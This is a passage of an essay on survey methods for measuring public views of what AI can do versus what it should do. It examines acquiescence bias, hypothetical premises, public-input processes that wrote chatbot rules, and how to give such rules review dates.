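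If every statement in a survey favours AI, people who readily agree with statements will seem to think both that AI is capable and that it deserves more authority. This can make separate judgments look like a single attitude. If some statements favour AI and others oppose it, readily agreeing can make a single attitude look like two. The *General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* has 12 favourable items, such as "Artificial intelligence can provide new economic opportunities for this country", and 8 unfavourable ones, such as "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people". Someone who agrees with all 20 will seem to both support and oppose AI.

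*Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that the scale's creators advise against combining its positive and negative items into one score. People may really see both great opportunities and great dangers in AI, as the German survey suggests, but agreement bias could also help to keep the two sets of items apart. If the capacity statements in a survey are all favorable to AI and the entitlement statements are all in favor of limiting it, a factor analysis that finds separate capacity and entitlement factors is therefore weak evidence that people judge the two separately.

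One common remedy is to replace agree-disagree options with ones specific to the question, for example by asking how fairly AI could sentence people, from "not at all fairly" to "extremely fairly". *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) points out that little evidence shows this gives better data. Specific options would at least prevent people from rating AI highly just by agreeing.

### Refusing the premise

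Many studies of AI ask people to imagine something they may not believe. Economists have the same problem with contingent valuation, in which people say what they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner air. Cameron, Deshazo and Johnson (2007), in *'Scenario Adjustment' in Stated Preference Research*, describe two ways respondents end up answering a different question. Some reject the scenario, choosing to keep things as they are because they don't believe the alternative would work. Others adjust it, assuming that the outcome in their own case would differ from the one described.

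The survey of 940 occupations could have had both problems. When asked to imagine that AI outperforms people at much lower cost, some participants may have still judged the AI they knew. Others may have accepted that AI therapists could be better on average but assumed that an AI therapist would not help someone like themselves.

People who reject a hypothetical premise can appear to separate what AI ought to be from what it can be, even when they base one judgment on the other. Suppose that 60 people in 100 oppose AI sentencing, all because they think it would be unfair. A researcher asks them to imagine that it is fair. Thirty do so and change their minds, but the other 30 don't believe it and still say no. The researcher would wrongly conclude that those 30 oppose AI sentencing on principle.

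Researchers can look for such answers by asking people afterwards what they had imagined. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research*, the published version of the economists' paper, shows how to correct for adjusted scenarios with follow-up questions, using an existing survey about paying for programmes that reduce health risks. Researchers studying AI sentencing could ask, "When you answered, how fair did you think the AI would be?" The answers would also reveal people who, as collapse predicts, dislike AI so much that they cannot imagine it doing well.

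When people do accept a premise, the wording can create the separation the researcher is looking for. The German survey asked people to assume that each development came true before they judged its value. Mun and colleagues first asked whether a technology should be developed, then whether participants would use it "if" it existed. People can infer from this wording that they may say no to the first question and yes to the second. Such surveys show that people can separate the judgments with help, but they might not do so when a news story or a petition raises both at once.

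An experiment could check whether people separate the questions only when told to assume that the development happens, by giving that instruction to half the participants. If people need the instruction, the correlation between their answers should be higher in the half that doesn't get it. Otherwise, the correlation should be about the same in both halves.

### What a moderate correlation can mean

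A little arithmetic shows how much a shared response style, such as a habit of agreeing, can distort a correlation. Suppose that each answer depends on the attitude it is meant to measure, with a loading of 0.7, and on a response style, with a loading of 0.5. The rest is noise. If the style is unrelated to the attitudes, then:

Observed correlation = (0.7 × 0.7 × true correlation) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.49 × true correlation + 0.25

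The table shows the result when researchers ask one question of each kind, when they average many questions of each kind, and when they word the entitlement question against AI and reverse its scores.

| True correlation | One question each | Many questions averaged | Entitlement question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

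Response style alone can produce a correlation of 0.25 between two unrelated judgments, which many researchers would report as a modest link. Asking more questions increases this false correlation, because averaging the answers removes random noise but leaves the response style. Reversing the entitlement question makes response style lower the correlation instead, so a true correlation of 0.5 disappears from the results.

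Moreover, researchers rarely know how strong the response style is. If an answer's loading on its attitude is 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.5 could mean any of the following:

- With no shared style, the true correlation is about 1, as collapse predicts.
- With a style loading of 0.5, it is about 0.5.
- With a style loading of 0.7, it is about 0, as separation predicts.

The last case is extreme because it allows for almost no noise. But a moderate correlation alone does not prove either that people conflate what AI can be with what it ought to be or that they separate the two.

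Distortions like these occur in real surveys. Across 160 tests, *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found that agreement bias can severely change the strength of the relationship between two attitudes and even reverse its direction. The size of the bias varied between samples and topics, so the loading of 0.5 is only an illustration. Researchers commonly try to correct for the bias by using equal numbers of positively and negatively worded statements, but the estimated relationships depended on whether they did this and on which statistical model they chose.

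Other correlations in a survey can sometimes show how strong a response style could have been. In the German survey, risk and value ratings had a correlation of −0.749. A habit of choosing the high end of every scale would have raised this figure. Even if people's true views of risk and value were exact opposites, such a habit could have added at most about 0.13, assuming it affected all the ratings equally. The true link between likelihood and value would therefore still be weak, so a response style is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation between them in that survey by hiding a strong one.

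### A study that could decide between the three views

A decisive study would measure each judgment in several ways. To measure what people think AI can do, researchers could ask how many of 100 criminal sentences set by AI a panel of senior judges would call fair, or whether an AI or an average human judge would be fairer. To measure what people think AI should be allowed to do, researchers could have them vote on a law that permits AI sentencing, or choose how much authority to give AI, from none to the final decision.

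Researchers can remove the effect of response style by asking questions in different formats. If the formats share no style, the correlation between a capacity answer in one and an entitlement answer in another will be 0.49 times the true correlation, without the 0.25 that a shared style adds. Two capacity answers in different formats will have a correlation of 0.49. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives the true one. For example, if the first is 0.25, the true correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.5. In practice, the loadings would differ and some response habits would carry over between formats, so researchers would need more than two formats.

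Correlations would still not show which judgment influences the other, so researchers would also independently vary what people are told about AI's ability and how much they approve of it. All participants would read about the same sentencing system. They would be randomly told that an independent court had found it either fairer than human judges or about as fair. Separately, they would be randomly told that its maker either treats its cleaners well or cheats them of their wages. The information about the cleaners should change how people feel about the system but gives them little reason to change their view of its fairness, especially since the maker did not run the tests.

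*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* has already used part of this design. Participants read that experts expect AI either to become highly intelligent, perhaps more so than people, or never to match human intelligence. But the researchers called these stories "optimistic" and "pessimistic", and readers may have reacted to the tone as well as the information. Varying approval separately would help distinguish the two reactions.

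Half the participants would answer each question under a time limit, since hurried people more often call immoral acts impossible. Hurry may also strengthen agreement bias. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a theory that people accept a statement automatically and need effort to reconsider it. The hurried group should therefore choose between named options instead of rating their agreement with statements. Participants would also read the story before the clock started, so that slow readers would not have to guess.

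Finally, researchers would interview some participants about what they understood, as Thompson did with questions about obligation. They would ask what "fair" and "allowed" meant, whether participants believed the court's findings, and whether the story about the cleaners made them doubt the software. That doubt would be an inference about the software's ability rather than a sign that participants had failed to separate what it can be from what it ought to be.

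The three views predict different results:

| | Collapse | Separation | Inferential link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation after removing response style | Near 1 | Near 0 | Higher for AI sentencing than for uses where fairness matters less |
| Court finds the system fairer | Support for AI sentencing rises only if people like AI more, and support for unrelated uses rises too | Only the fairness estimate rises | Fairness estimate and support for AI sentencing rise |
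| Maker cheats its cleaners | Fairness estimate and support both fall | Fairness estimate stays the same, though support may fall | Fairness estimate stays the same, and support falls only if people think the conduct is a reason to reject the system |
| People answer quickly | The cleaners affect the fairness estimate at least as much | Fairness estimate and support remain unrelated | The court's finding may affect support less, because inference takes thought |

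The study would have to be large. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* needed 352 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. If one belief changes another only indirectly, the difference could plausibly be half as large, and detecting it would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,400. Comparing hurried with unhurried participants would take even more.

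The results might also be mixed. Suppose the court's finding raises support for AI sentencing by 10 percentage points and support for AI-written advertisements by 3. Fairness in court is no reason to let AI write advertisements, so those 3 points probably come from people liking AI more. If liking AI more affects both uses equally, the other 7 points come from what people inferred from the system's fairness.

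## What public-input processes ask, and what a merged attitude would do to them

In collective-input processes, organisations ask the public how AI should behave and write rules from the answers. They rarely ask participants what they think AI can do. But people have beliefs about AI's abilities in mind when they say how it should behave, so those beliefs can influence the rules without anyone noticing. A general liking or disliking of AI can influence the rules in the same way.

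The top result of one early exercise mixes a wish with a belief. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence in June 2023 about what they wanted to make sure of so that AI would be safe for the public. The ending they ranked highest was avoiding overreliance on AI that people, including researchers, do not fully understand. Someone who chose this ending probably wants people to rely on AI less and also believes that nobody fully understands it. The ranking does not show whether she would be happy for people to rely on AI more if researchers came to understand it much better, or would still want people to make their own decisions.

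### Rules that the public wrote for a chatbot

Later that year, the same organisation and the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot on rules from the public, a process that *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They told participants that their input would become rules for an AI chatbot. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127, and 275 statements were left after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

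A program sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.72 and just miss it. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles for choosing between two answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI model then applied these principles to pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train the chatbot.

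The researchers' beliefs about what the chatbot could do affected which statements they kept. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything, and "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because new principles could not supply it with news. Both decisions made sense for training this chatbot, but the statements described what participants wanted, and AI has since become more able to do both. Many chatbots can search the web, and AI agents can send emails, so companies now have to decide whether an agent that finds evidence of a crime should tell anyone. If the researchers had kept the first statement and marked it as not yet possible, they would have a record of what the public thought about this.

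### Norms, traits and mixtures of the two

Because the researchers asked for principles, participants had little chance to say what they thought AI was like. None of the public statements printed in the paper is a plain claim such as "AI makes things up". But many are about more than conduct, as this sample shows:

| What the statement is about | Examples, some shortened |
|---|---|
| How AI should act | AI should not encourage racism; it should ask for clarification if a question is unclear; it should not lie |
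| What AI should be or have | AI should have emotion; it should always know it is an AI; it should not wish to eradicate humans |
| How AI should act, given what it is like | AI should warn users not to rely on it as their only source; it should say that it lacks definite answers; it should admit to flaws |

The statements in the bottom row are the hardest to interpret because people can vote "agree" for different reasons. Someone who thinks AI often gets things wrong has a good reason to want it to send users to other sources, but that reason would weaken if AI became more reliable. Someone else might think people should always check more than one source, however good the first one is.

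The statements in the middle row changed when the researchers merged them with others. They combined the view that AI should not have the ambition to rule humans with the view that it should not rule them into a principle about what AI does or tries to do. "The AI should always know it is an AI" became part of a principle about telling users that they are talking to an AI. These changes are understandable, because a principle for choosing between two written answers can apply only to their text. But a participant who wrote about ambition may have been worried about what AI is like on the inside, and a chatbot could fully follow the final principle without addressing that worry.

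In another case, the public's wish about what AI ought to be seems to have become a chatbot's claim about what it is. One of the public's principles favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the chatbot trained on these principles whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said that it was designed to learn continuously. A comparison chatbot, trained the same way on Anthropic's own principles, said that it could not. The comparison chatbot's answer is closer to the truth, because such a model does not keep learning from its conversations after training. The researchers chose their prompts to bring out differences between the two chatbots, so this may not happen often.

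The votes give little sign that participants were simply for or against AI. Few agreed that AI should have emotion, as an enthusiast might, or that it should not give advice, as an opponent might. Two of the statements that failed because the groups disagreed were about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, or personal responsibility above collective welfare. That looks more like ordinary American politics than a split over AI itself. However, all participants had some interest in AI, and an exercise about how a chatbot should behave offers little to someone who wants no chatbots at all.

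### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests someone might make to a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, but they did not write or vote on rules. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but did not ask them to read it. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

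The 80% figure depends on how the reasoning model read the Model Spec, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI had also trained that model on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. Agreeing on which of four answers is best is also different from agreeing with the rule a company would use to justify that choice.

To turn disagreements into proposed changes, a researcher read the responses and suggested new wording. Separately, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. For example, the company kept its restrictions on tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed allowing erotica for consenting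 adults.

After the public had finished ranking, OpenAI's reviewers considered, among other things, whether a model could reliably work out what a user intends, which is a judgment about capacity. It would help if OpenAI published which proposals failed for this kind of reason, because it should reconsider them when its models improve. Better models are no reason to reconsider a proposal rejected on principle. OpenAI did not go back to participants to check that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

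### Asking for the reasons as well

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) covers another part of the same study, in which participants gave reasons for their preferences. After ranking the answers to a request, they rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. For instance, when a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants favoured citing evidence from real trials and opposed hinting that poorer people are lazy.

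These criteria provide much more information than a ranking does. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. They preferred the answer that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the remaining errors must come from disagreement among participants, which no single set of criteria could predict.

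But the criteria describe the answer, so they may not show what people believe about the AI that wrote it. One user wanted help adopting a child from Guatemala with forged documents, and one of the main criteria for a good answer was that it recommend experts in Guatemalan adoption law. A participant may want this because she thinks AI gets the law wrong. Or she may think adoptions should be handled by a qualified person who can lose their licence for bad advice. She would give the same rating in both cases, though only the first reason depends on how much AI knows about law.

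The cleaning may also have removed some signs that participants objected on principle. Language models discarded criteria that seemed too subjective, contradictory, unclear or largely irrelevant to the request. They might well have discarded a remark like "AI has no business answering this" because it contains no usable instruction.

### Removing the factual questions

The most direct way to keep facts out of a set of values is to delete the questions about facts. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, did this with an international survey that covers 92 countries and asks about matters such as family, work, religion and politics. They sorted its 59 groups of questions into three kinds:

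- Prescriptive: how people ought to behave, such as whether children should be obedient.
- Descriptive: what the world is like, such as whether elections are fair.
- Primitive: basic convictions and personal practices, such as belief in God.

They kept 41 groups as prescriptive and removed the other 18. Language models then turned the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. Each example has an invented request for advice, a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one she would not.

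Even researchers with written definitions had trouble sorting the questions. Two of them, working independently, gave the same label to only 47 of the 59 groups. They kept the 35 groups that either of them had called prescriptive and added six more after a second look. If researchers disagree this often about whether a question concerns facts or values, respondents probably do too.

An answer to a question about values can also rest on a belief about facts. The survey asks whether bribery is justifiable. One person may say yes because she sees nothing wrong with it, and another because she believes that officials in her country will do nothing without a bribe. Their answers to the descriptive questions might have shown this difference, but the researchers had removed them. They also told the language model to write the preferred reply as a "strong value-grounded argument". The second person's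 training examples would therefore defend bribery as a matter of value, even though she may only want officials to do their jobs.

The same thing could happen to answers about AI, though this survey did not cover them. An organiser might separate two statements by keeping "AI should not give legal advice" and deleting "AI often gets the law wrong". If the first person to say both meant the second as her reason for the first, the organiser has also deleted information a company could use to decide when to reconsider the rule.

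### An invented vote on medical diagnosis

Companies and the public may already want different rules on medical advice. Anthropic's own principles, which Huang and colleagues used for their comparison chatbot, discouraged giving it. None of the public's 75 principles closely matches this, although participants could vote on a statement that AI should not act as if it is giving official medical or legal advice.

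The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that organisers ask 1,000 people whether AI should diagnose illness, and 600 say that it should not. The organisers then ask everyone to suppose that AI outdoes doctors at diagnosis, and only 350 still say no. If nobody changed from yes to no, the public consists of three groups:

- 400 people would allow AI diagnosis in either case.
- 250 people object only while AI is no better than doctors.
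- 350 people object in either case.

Most organisers would ask only the first question. They could then make one of three mistakes, depending on how people's judgments about AI are related.

If people infer what AI should do from what it can do, the organisers may record a doubt about AI's ability as a lasting norm. They would report that 60% of the public wants a rule against AI diagnosis. Once AI outperforms doctors, only 35% would still support that rule, but no one could tell from its wording that the situation had changed.

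Rules that companies write for themselves become outdated as AI gains new abilities. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of the company's rules compensate for its models' limited intelligence. One advised earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculation questions, which newer models learn to do during training. Similarly, one of Anthropic's principles favoured answers that do not imply that the AI can take any action other than writing. That was sensible for a chatbot that could only write, but it would be misleading for an agent that can book a flight. Companies can drop such rules whenever they like, but a rule chosen by public vote is harder to drop because the company would seem to be overruling the public.

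If people separate the two judgments, organisers may instead dismiss a moral objection as ignorance. They might assume that all 600 opponents underestimate AI, publish figures on its accuracy and wait for the opposition to fade. But 350 of them would still object, some perhaps because they think a person should tell a patient she has cancer, or that patients need someone they can hold responsible for a mistake. This error is easy to make because people with moral objections often give practical reasons, as opponents of AI did in the moralization study, and an organiser who hears "it makes too many mistakes" will naturally reply with an error rate.

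A merged attitude would also make general dislike of AI look like agreement on many separate rules. Suppose the organisers ask 1,000 people about ten restrictions on AI, in areas such as medicine, schools and courts, and 60% support each one. If people judged each restriction independently, only about 6 of them would support all ten (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006), compared with 600 if a single attitude determined every answer.

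The totals would be identical, so a report listing them would seem to show ten majorities in both cases. Under collapse, the organisers would have measured one attitude ten times. If good news about AI then won over 150 of the 600, all ten restrictions would lose their majorities at once. A general liking of AI could likewise produce majorities for ten permissions. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need each person's answers, not just the totals. Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes without names, so others could look for such a pattern, though each person voted on only about 34 statements. A habit of agreeing or other effects of question wording could also produce the pattern.

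Scoring statements by their support in both groups gives some protection. If one group liked AI and the other did not, a rule that appealed to only one group would fail. But the method would not help if most people in both groups had the same general attitude.

### What a ranking avoids and what it hides

Ranking concrete answers makes the last problem less likely. All four answers come from an AI, so disliking AI is usually no reason to prefer one of them, and there is no statement for participants to agree with out of habit. Participants can also judge each answer without guessing how well AI would do, although few could tell whether a diagnosis was correct.

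A ranking cannot easily record the view that AI should not be doing the task. Suppose a user describes a pain in her chest. One answer lists likely causes and another tells her to see a doctor. All 600 opponents of AI diagnosis might rank the second answer first, 250 because they doubt the AI and 350 because they think diagnosis is a doctor's job. A researcher who saw only the rankings would not know that the 250 who doubt the AI might change their preference as AI improves. And if all four answers offered a diagnosis, the opponents would still have to put one first, so their rankings might not show their objection.

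People can also have reasons that a researcher would not guess. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers both politely ask what this means. The person who compared them preferred the longer one, explaining that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase the message in English, seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, a researcher might conclude that people want more detail.

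Bell and colleagues add that rankings rarely reveal the principles that models already follow. For example, if none of the answers helps a terrorist, nobody can rank such an answer last. They therefore combine people's reasons for their rankings with general statements of what people want from AI. In their evaluation, people preferred the resulting principles to a set that a similar method had inferred from rankings alone.

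Their general statements come from a survey of 1,500 people, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines in detail. Participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Nobody asked them what they thought AI was capable of, but some separated that from what they wanted. One wrote that AI has no feelings but that "a false compassion would go a long way". Another wanted AI to create the illusion that it could empathise.

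Others seemed less sure that the two judgments could be separated. One participant called empathy the most important thing for understanding another person, and doubted that AI could show it. Participants also disagreed about how AI ought to sound. Of the roughly 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% opposed it and the rest had mixed feelings. Most people who asked for warmth did not say whether they thought AI could feel, so these answers show that some people separate the two judgments unprompted, but not how many.

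Participants also put conditions on their wishes. One wrote that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another that it should say so if it did not know an answer. As models become able to answer more questions, the second condition will arise less often, and nobody will need to rewrite the rule.

### Better questions and rules that expire

Organisers could avoid many of these mistakes by asking each participant how well AI does a task as well as whether people should let it do the task. In the invented vote, suppose that 150 of the 600 opponents say that AI already outdoes doctors. They cannot be objecting because they think it is worse. The other 450 do think so, but this pair of questions does not reveal whether it is why they object. For that, the organisers need the conditional question, which asks people to suppose that AI is better. Together, the answers divide the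 opponents as follows:

| | Think AI already outdoes doctors | Do not think so |
|---|---|---|
| Object even if AI outdoes doctors | 150 | 200 |
| Object only while it does not | 0 | 250 |

The 200 people in the top right are the easiest to misjudge. They think AI is worse than doctors and object to AI diagnosis, so an organiser who asked only the paired questions would probably assume that accurate information could persuade them to accept it.

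When organisers ask a conditional question, they have to define "better". They could define it as "misses fewer serious illnesses than family doctors do, according to tests at independent hospitals", which people can picture and somebody could later check. As the survey of 940 occupations showed, researchers can ask the public such questions on a large scale, though some people will refuse to accept the premise. Accuracy is only one possible condition. The organisers could also ask whether people would accept AI diagnosis if a doctor approved each result, or if patients could claim compensation for mistakes.

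Supporters should get conditional questions too, because a permission can depend on a mistaken belief just as a ban can. Some of the 400 people who would allow AI diagnosis may overestimate its current accuracy, and they might withdraw their support if tests showed that it missed more illnesses than doctors do.

Another option is to brief participants before they answer. Six participants met OpenAI after the exercise in June 2023 and, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, wanted more accessible information about how AI systems work. Huang and colleagues say they could have shown people examples of how models behave. For communities with little experience of AI, they recommend more teaching about what it can and cannot do.

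But a briefing can easily become an advertisement or a warning. It would help if supporters and opponents of AI diagnosis both had to approve the text, and if it described typical errors as well as average accuracy. The organisers could also brief a random half of the participants to see what difference the briefing makes. They should not expect it to make people more favourable, since acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland after ChatGPT launched. They also should not assume that people whose answers don't change failed to understand.

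Because AI changes quickly, even a good briefing will soon be out of date, and so will any rule that depends on it. OpenAI says that it usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, and it revises the document as they improve. Public exercises take longer to organise, so their rules need a review date. They also need a note of what each rule depends on. For diagnosis, the entry might read:

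- Rule: AI should not diagnose illness.
- Support: 600 of 1,000 people now, and 350 if AI outdoes doctors.
- Belief behind some of that support: AI misses more serious illnesses than family doctors do.
- Review: in one year, or sooner if independent hospitals find that this is no longer true.

At the review, the organisers should ask a new sample of people, because those who said better AI would change their minds may be wrong about themselves. A rule that rests mainly on moral objections also deserves a review, since people's moral views change, but a better AI test score is no reason to hold that review sooner.

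If the ban lost its majority, a large minority would still object to AI diagnosis. Giving every patient the right to a human doctor is one way to accommodate them. The Model Spec similarly combines hard rules that users cannot override with defaults that they can. A chatbot could, for example, refer people to a doctor by default and offer a diagnosis only on request. This would satisfy people who do not want an AI to diagnose them, but not those who think AI should not diagnose anyone.

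### Whether separating facts from values takes power from citizens

Some democrats would object to separating people's factual judgments from their moral ones. A citizen who says that AI should not diagnose illness may be weighing its accuracy together with the cost, the motives of the companies that sell it and what happens to patients when it goes wrong. She may not be able to say how much each of these matters to her, and nobody demands that of voters in an election. If organisers split her judgment into a factual part and a moral part, they may end up with two answers that she would not recognise as her view.

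The split could also give power to experts. In the invented vote, a panel that declares AI better than doctors can turn a majority of 600 for the ban into a minority of 350. The company that makes the AI might have paid for the tests. Whether AI is better is also partly a question of values. It might miss fewer cancers than doctors but send more healthy people for painful biopsies. Medical experts can count both kinds of error, but they have no special authority to say how many of those biopsies are acceptable for each cancer found early.

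Steingrüber and Baum give some support to this objection in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). They argue that a rule for AI has to reflect every relevant reason, including moral, legal and social ones. Someone has to identify the reasons, judge how strong each one is and combine them into a verdict. Reasons of different kinds can interact, and people disagree about how. For example, some think moral reasons always override legal ones, and others do not. This makes it risky to ask about one reason at a time and add up the answers.

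Steingrüber and Baum discuss moral experts, such as philosophers who might work out the right rules for everyone else. Many writers worry that such experts would impose their values on the public. Factual experts seem less threatening, but they could do the same if they also decided which objections count as factual.

The best reply is that organisers already separate facts from values, usually after the public has taken part. Researchers and company staff, in some cases using language models, have decided which of the public's wishes were feasible, which criteria were clear enough to keep and which survey questions were about values. Participants had no say in these decisions. A conditional question at least lets participants say for themselves whether their objections depend on what AI can do, and they can answer that nothing would change their minds.

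Organisers can also limit the effect of the experts' findings. If hospitals report that AI has overtaken doctors, organisers should hold another vote and keep the rule in force until then. The 250 people who said that better AI would change their minds could look at the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. Participants could choose in advance who runs the tests and how to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy.

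Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public can do the job well alone, and they describe several ways to share it. In one, the public says which reasons matter and experts add any missing ones. In another, experts can veto some of the public's reasons. The first seems safer here, because an expert with a veto could reject a moral objection by calling it a factual mistake.

This still leaves organisers some power, because they choose which conditions to ask about and who writes the briefing. They should therefore publish the answers to both questions and use them for different purposes. The 600 who object to AI diagnosis now were judging AI as they believe it to be, all things considered, so today's rule should follow their answer. The 350 who would object in any case show how much support the rule would probably keep if AI improved.
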